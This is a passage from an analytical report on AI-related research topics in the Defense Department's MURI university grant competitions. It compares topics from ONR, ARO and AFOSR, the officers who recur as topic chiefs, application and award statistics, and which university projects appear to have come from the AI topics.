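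The proposed solution is a shared ontology into which every device can map its data, including kinds of data that nobody anticipated. Part of the problem is mathematical, since making a representation more compact may make it less informative or easier to attack. The Department of Defense expected contributions from linguistics, cognitive science, physics, mathematics, computer science and ontology engineering. The topic refers to the military only when it names defense as one of several fields that already use ontologies. ARO did not mention battlefield sensors with weak radio links, though they are an obvious application.

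ARO had worked on a related problem in FY2017. In Topic 19, with Liyi Dai as chief, it sought a theory of how much meaningful information is contained in mixed data such as images, speech and sensor readings. The Office of Naval Research's announcement allowed up to $2.25 million a year for teams with British partners, with the British government paying those partners' share. Dai isn't listed on the FY2026 topic. ARO's interest may have outlasted Dai's involvement, or another officer may have arrived at a similar problem separately.

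### Autonomy and the study of people

In both FY2026 topics on autonomy, ONR sought ideas for robots from humans, at different levels of detail. The topic on brain-inspired models concerns robots that use vision and touch to assemble objects and take them apart. The robots should work out why a step failed and immediately change the plan. ONR wrote in March 2025 that transformers, the type of neural network behind most large language models, struggled with reasoning over long time horizons. It wanted teams to improve large models using processes found in the brain, and to make them smaller and more efficient.

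One suggestion was traveling waves, patterns of activity that move across the cortex. The Department of Defense reported that model networks with such waves learned 100 times faster and could retain inputs 100 times longer. It gave no reference for these figures. A gain in a model network also may not carry over to a robot handling real objects.

Practice makes the steps of a skill automatic, so experts can no longer reliably describe what they do. In Topic 21, ONR gave this as a reason why many attempts over half a century to copy human skill explicitly in robots had failed. It proposed recording people's brain responses along with detailed measurements of their surroundings to identify the cues they actually use. Researchers could then alter those cues in virtual reality to see what changes, and build the results into autonomous systems.

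ONR limited Topic 21 to physical tasks that both people and machines could do, and that people can learn with some instruction and moderate practice. It emphasized levels above individual neural circuits, which distinguishes the topic from the brain-inspired one. The work would combine robotics and control theory with neuroscience, training research and ecological psychology, which studies perception and action in real surroundings.

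The military interest here is in building or repairing a dock or an aircraft hangar at a remote base, driving aggressively, and loading awkward cargo. To illustrate robots' limits, ONR noted that it was still remarkably hard for them to build complex models from construction toys meant for children aged seven to twelve.

The other offices have combined AI with brain science too. ARO did so in its adversarial topic, and the title of an AFOSR topic in the Office of Naval Research's FY2022 announcement joined neural systems with "competent autonomy". MURI's multidisciplinary requirement may encourage this, since an officer who wants to fund machine learning can naturally pair it with neuroscience.

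### Explanation and teaming as parts of other topics

Three of the nine topics include explaining what an AI system does, but none is mainly about it. In FY2013, ONR wanted common-sense explanations of moral decisions. In FY2020, one of the eight research areas in its deep learning topic was mapping neural networks onto logical or causal structures that would support better explanations. AFOSR's ethics topic briefly mentions explainability. In each case, explanation serves another aim, such as trust or verification. By contrast, the comparison with the brain in ONR's generative AI topic is based on the idea that evaluators can often manage without a detailed understanding.

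Human-machine teaming had its own topics in FY2021 and FY2022, but in FY2026 it appears only as part of other topics. AFOSR wanted its ethical methods to work for people judging machines, machines judging people, and mixed groups. ONR asked how people and AI agents should cooperate to evaluate a generative model, so the teaming is for testing AI rather than using it on a mission.

### Topic chiefs who recur

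Some ONR officers were chiefs of more than one topic. Steinberg was a chief of the FY2017 assurance topic and both FY2026 robotics topics, and Kamgar-Parsi was a chief of the FY2020 deep learning topic and the FY2026 topic on brain-inspired models. One or both of them were chiefs of four of ONR's six topics in the table, so a few officers could account for much of ONR's lead in the count.

McKenna's topics give the best hint of how an officer's interests carry over. In FY2013 McKenna was chief of a topic on sleep and memory, and the Office of Naval Research's description discussed synchronized brain oscillations and how the hippocampus replays learned sequences. Thirteen years later, the topic on brain-inspired robots also discusses synchronized oscillations and the hippocampus's role in learning sequences, now as ideas for AI. Many neuroscientists study these subjects, so the overlap doesn't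 prove that McKenna wrote the later passage, but it is more specific evidence than McKenna's name appearing on both topics.

A person's name on several topics doesn't necessarily show that they promoted those topics. Malek-Madani was a chief on the deep learning topic, but also on topics about rare-element substitutes, bubbly flows around ships and Arctic sea-ice data. Malek-Madani therefore looks more like a mathematician whom colleagues bring in for help than someone promoting AI. Steinberg may appear on robotics topics because ONR assigns Steinberg that field, even if someone else first suggested the topics.

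One small sign suggests that chiefs write the descriptions. In an FY2026 topic on ocean currents, the Department of Defense told applicants to discuss exceptions with the "topic authors", where other descriptions say "topic chief". Other people may also contribute, since ONR's FY2026 topic on augmented reality lists eleven participants besides its chief, including McKenna, Kamgar-Parsi and staff from Army, Air Force and other defense research organizations.

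The descriptions do not show who had the idea first or how much internal review changed it. An outsider could tell only if the offices published earlier drafts and reviewers' comments.

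## Which AI topics led to awards

The Office of Naval Research's *Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program of the University Research Initiative (MURI)* (2025), the announcement for the FY2026 round, doesn't guarantee that any proposal on a given topic will win, and it allows several awards on one topic. An AI topic on the list could therefore lead to no project, one project, or several teams working on the same problem in parallel.

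### From white paper to grant

Topic chiefs respond to the white papers, expert panels judge the full proposals, and OSD then checks the process. GrantExec, a service that summarizes funding notices, lists the FY2026 criteria as scientific and technical merit, the potential for a significant advance in fundamental research, relevance to the department's mission, the team's qualifications, its facilities, and a reasonable budget.

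A good proposal can still fail for reasons unrelated to its science. The FY2026 rules include a security review, and the Office of Naval Research warned that researchers' disclosures about their other funding may make an applicant ineligible. Teams also can't use the competition to get more money for an existing project.

The offices keep some influence over the research after the award. The Office of Naval Research called close management by program officers "key to the program's success". The Army Research Office may use cooperative agreements, which give the government a larger part in the work than an ordinary grant does. An officer who thinks a project is moving away from the topic can therefore object.

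### How many teams compete

*DoD Awards $162M to 23 FY 2016 Projects* (Adams, 2016) and *DoD to Issue $169M in University Research Grants* (Adams, 2018) reported the results of two earlier rounds. The FY2023 figures come from the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2023 Research Funding Awards*, and the FY2024 figures come from a department release (Department of Defense, 2024). Dashes mark missing figures.

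| Competition | Topics | White papers | Full proposals | Awards | Total over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2016 | – | 270 | 88 | 23 | $162 million |
| FY2018 | – | – | – | 24 | $169 million |
| FY2021 | 26 | 298 (see below) | – | 25 | $179 million |
| FY2023 | 24 | – | – | 31 | $220 million |
| FY2024 | 25 | – | – | 30 | $221 million |
| FY2026 | 22 | 451 | 74 | 20 | $150 million |

MURI received about 12 white papers per award in FY2016 and about 23 in FY2026, but roughly one in four full proposals won in both years. Almost all of the increase in competition came before the full-proposal stage. There was one full proposal for every three white papers in FY2016 and one for every six in FY2026. A topic chief's early response probably matters more than it used to, even if it is formally just advice.

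The Department of Defense reported 298 "proposals" for FY2021, which a panel narrowed before choosing the winners. The 298 were most likely white papers. The FY2026 release, as reprinted by Newsroom America, describes the same process starting from white papers, and 298 would be about 12 per award, the same as in FY2016. If so, the number of white papers per award was flat until FY2021 and nearly doubled afterwards.

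None of these figures is broken down by topic, so it's impossible to tell whether AI topics attracted more than their share of the new applicants.

### FY2024, where the full list is public

The best evidence on what happens to AI topics comes from the Department of Defense's *FY2024 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)*, a list that pairs every winning project with its topic. All 25 topics received at least one award. AFOSR and ARO made exactly one award per topic, but ONR made 14 awards on nine topics, including two on each of its core AI topics:

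| ONR topic (FY2024) | Project title (one shortened) | Lead university and investigator |
|---|---|---|
| How groups of agents learn and decide | Algorithms, Learning, and Game Theory: The Foundations of Multi-Agent Systems | Columbia, Christos Papadimitriou |
| How groups of agents learn and decide | New Game Theory for New Agents | Michigan, Vijay Subramanian |
| Brain-inspired problem-solving for autonomous systems | REPRISM: Flexible Embodied Problem-Solving by Manipulating the Representational Prism | Brown, George Konidaris |
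| Brain-inspired problem-solving for autonomous systems | Overcoming Unexpected Failures using Neurocognitive Multi-abstraction Active Exploration | Carnegie Mellon, David Held |

As a result, core AI topics made up 8% of that year's list but 13% of its awards. ONR's lead over the other two offices is twice as large in awards as in topics.

ONR's topic on machine learning for heat transfer, which is adjacent to AI, also got two awards. Only two of ONR's six topics unrelated to AI did. ONR may have preferred AI, but the difference could also be chance. If ONR had chosen at random which five topics got a second award, all three AI-related topics would have been among them about 12% of the time. ONR may also have had more good proposals to choose from in those areas.

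Judging by their titles, the four projects stayed close to their topics. Both multi-agent teams chose game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do, although the topic's title doesn't mention it. UC San Diego, a partner on the Columbia team, illustrated its news of the awards with a swarm of robots that can explore or map an unknown area. The project's title refers to foundations, so the swarm is probably an example of a possible use.

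A year after the Carnegie Mellon award, ONR took up a similar problem in its FY2026 topic on brain-inspired models, seeking robots that could work out why a step had failed and change their plans. The work ONR was already funding may have partly prompted the topic, or ONR's officers may have had the same problem in mind both times.

MIT was on all four of these teams, always as a partner, and on only five of the other 26 winning teams in the Department of Defense's list. MIT is large and strong in AI, so this doesn't necessarily mean its researchers had an inside advantage. But ONR's second awards brought in less variety than four separate teams would suggest.

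### AI projects under other topics

Some teams brought AI into topics whose titles don't mention it. AFOSR's FY2024 topic "Modeling and Measuring Multilevel Resonance" went to an Indiana University team studying how beliefs and narratives interact "in the Era of Generative AI". The department announced that award in March 2024, a year before any MURI topic in the nine lists had generative AI in its title. A Yale-led team won an award for a project called "AI-Guided Self-Organization" under an ONR topic on synchronization.

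Two AFOSR mathematics topics looked as if they might involve AI despite their mathematical wording. According to the Department of Defense, a Stanford team won one with "Mathematics of Digital Twins" (a digital twin is a computer model updated with data to match a real object), and a University of Delaware team won the other with "Tensor Approaches for Simulating Kinetic Systems". Either team may use machine learning, but the titles are little evidence that AFOSR's mathematicians were sponsoring AI research under another name.

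### Older topics and their projects

ARO's FY2020 topic on adversarial machine learning probably led to a project at the University of Pennsylvania. The Daily Pennsylvanian (2020) reported that a team under Insup Lee, a computer scientist, would design machine learning that is less vulnerable to malicious actors and can apply earlier knowledge in new domains. The link to the topic is an inference, but the team's membership supports it well. The team included Julia Parish-Morris, a psychiatry professor at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Few computer security proposals would need a psychiatry professor, but ARO had suggested borrowing from theories of childhood learning.

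The link between topic and award is easier to see for ARO's FY2021 topic, "Cyber Autonomy through Robust Learning and Effective Human/Bot Teaming". Executive Gov lists "Cohesive and Robust Human-Bot Cybersecurity Teams" among ARO's new projects, at $1.25 million a year. The project's title repeats most of the topic's key terms, but not "learning". The U.S. Army's *Army awards grants to seven academic teams* reports seven ARO awards in that round. ARO had eight topics in FY2021, so at least one other topic received no award.

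A third project comes from FY2018, one of the two years missing from the topic count just before AI topics became common. In UT Austin's *Creating Truly Autonomous Systems is the Goal*, Ufuk Topcu, a specialist in formal methods and control, describes algorithms that would learn "on the fly", use the laws of physics, and come with verifiable guarantees of safety and performance. The team's ultimate aim, a fairly specific military purpose for basic research, was to lose fewer drones to unforeseen failures or damage. The project shows that MURI was already funding AI research before the increase in AI topics seen by FY2020. UT Austin credits the award to the Defense Department as a whole, so the sponsoring office is unclear.

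The same is true of a $7.5 million project on "neuro-autonomous" robots for land, sea and air, which Boston University announced in *BU-led research team wins competitive $7.5 million MURI grant*. Yannis Paschalidis, who leads the project, told the university that people and animals navigate better than robots, and that the team would take inspiration from how people and animals use spatial memory and combine different senses.

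Universities usually announce a grant when it begins, so these accounts describe plans. The University of Maryland's *UMD Leads MURI to Build Smarter Artificial Intelligence* describes a $7.5 million project on astrocytes, star-shaped brain cells that AI researchers have mostly ignored in favor of neurons. This team has also published a design. Its 2026 paper in *Neurocomputing* presents a network that connects artificial neurons and artificial astrocytes to imitate how the two cell types communicate. The project is still meant to determine whether astrocytes make AI systems better.

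### FY2026

The department announced 20 awards for FY2026's 22 topics, so at least two topics received none. Each second award on a topic would add one to that number. Second awards on five topics, as ONR made in FY2024, would leave seven topics unfunded.

Five of the FY2026 topics are about AI, counting ONR's topic on skilled performance, but they may not all have become research projects. If the department had dropped exactly two topics at random, the chance that at least one of these five was among them would be about 41%.

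As of early December 2026, the department doesn't seem to have published a list of the winning projects. Newsroom America's reprint of the release gives totals, including the 57 universities involved, but no topics or teams. Some universities have announced their own awards. Ferrell's *Ghimire to lead multi-institutional U.S. Army research grant* (24 November) reports that Nirmal Ghimire of Notre Dame will lead an ARO project on altermagnets, a newly discovered class of magnetic materials. The project was almost certainly funded under ARO's topic "Altermagnetic Topology", which has nothing to do with AI.

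The best lead on an AI award is a University of Texas at Austin announcement, carried by Targeted News Service on 3 December, that its researchers had recently won two MURI awards to build "Safe, Trustworthy Adaptive Autonomous Systems". The timing, five weeks after the department's release, suggests FY2026, and one of the awards could plausibly match AFOSR's topic on ethics and adaptive learning systems. But ONR's FY2025 topic "Safety of Intelligent Autonomous Systems under Dynamic Conditions" fits the announcement's wording even better.

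The date of a university's announcement also doesn't reliably show which competition produced the award. The University of Maryland presented its astrocyte project as new in June 2026, with ARO as the funder, but none of ARO's eight FY2026 topics resembles it. The project therefore probably came from an earlier competition, and a university may well describe a MURI award as new long after the round that produced it. No FY2026 award can yet be tied with confidence to any of the five AI topics.

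A full list would show which of those topics produced a project, and therefore drew at least one proposal that reviewers thought worth funding. It wouldn't show why the others got no award. The proposals may have been weak, the strongest team may have failed the security review, or the money may have run out. The money may well have run out in FY2026, when the department expected to spend about $170 million and awarded $150 million. The difference would have paid for two or three more average grants. But the shortfall doesn't prove that topics missed out for lack of money, because the FY2024 awards fell $55 million short of the department's estimate and every topic still got one.

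The losing proposals would help distinguish between these explanations, but the offices treat white papers and proposals as sensitive competitive information and disclose them only for evaluation. An AI topic would appear in the record as one award whether it attracted forty strong teams or a single adequate one.
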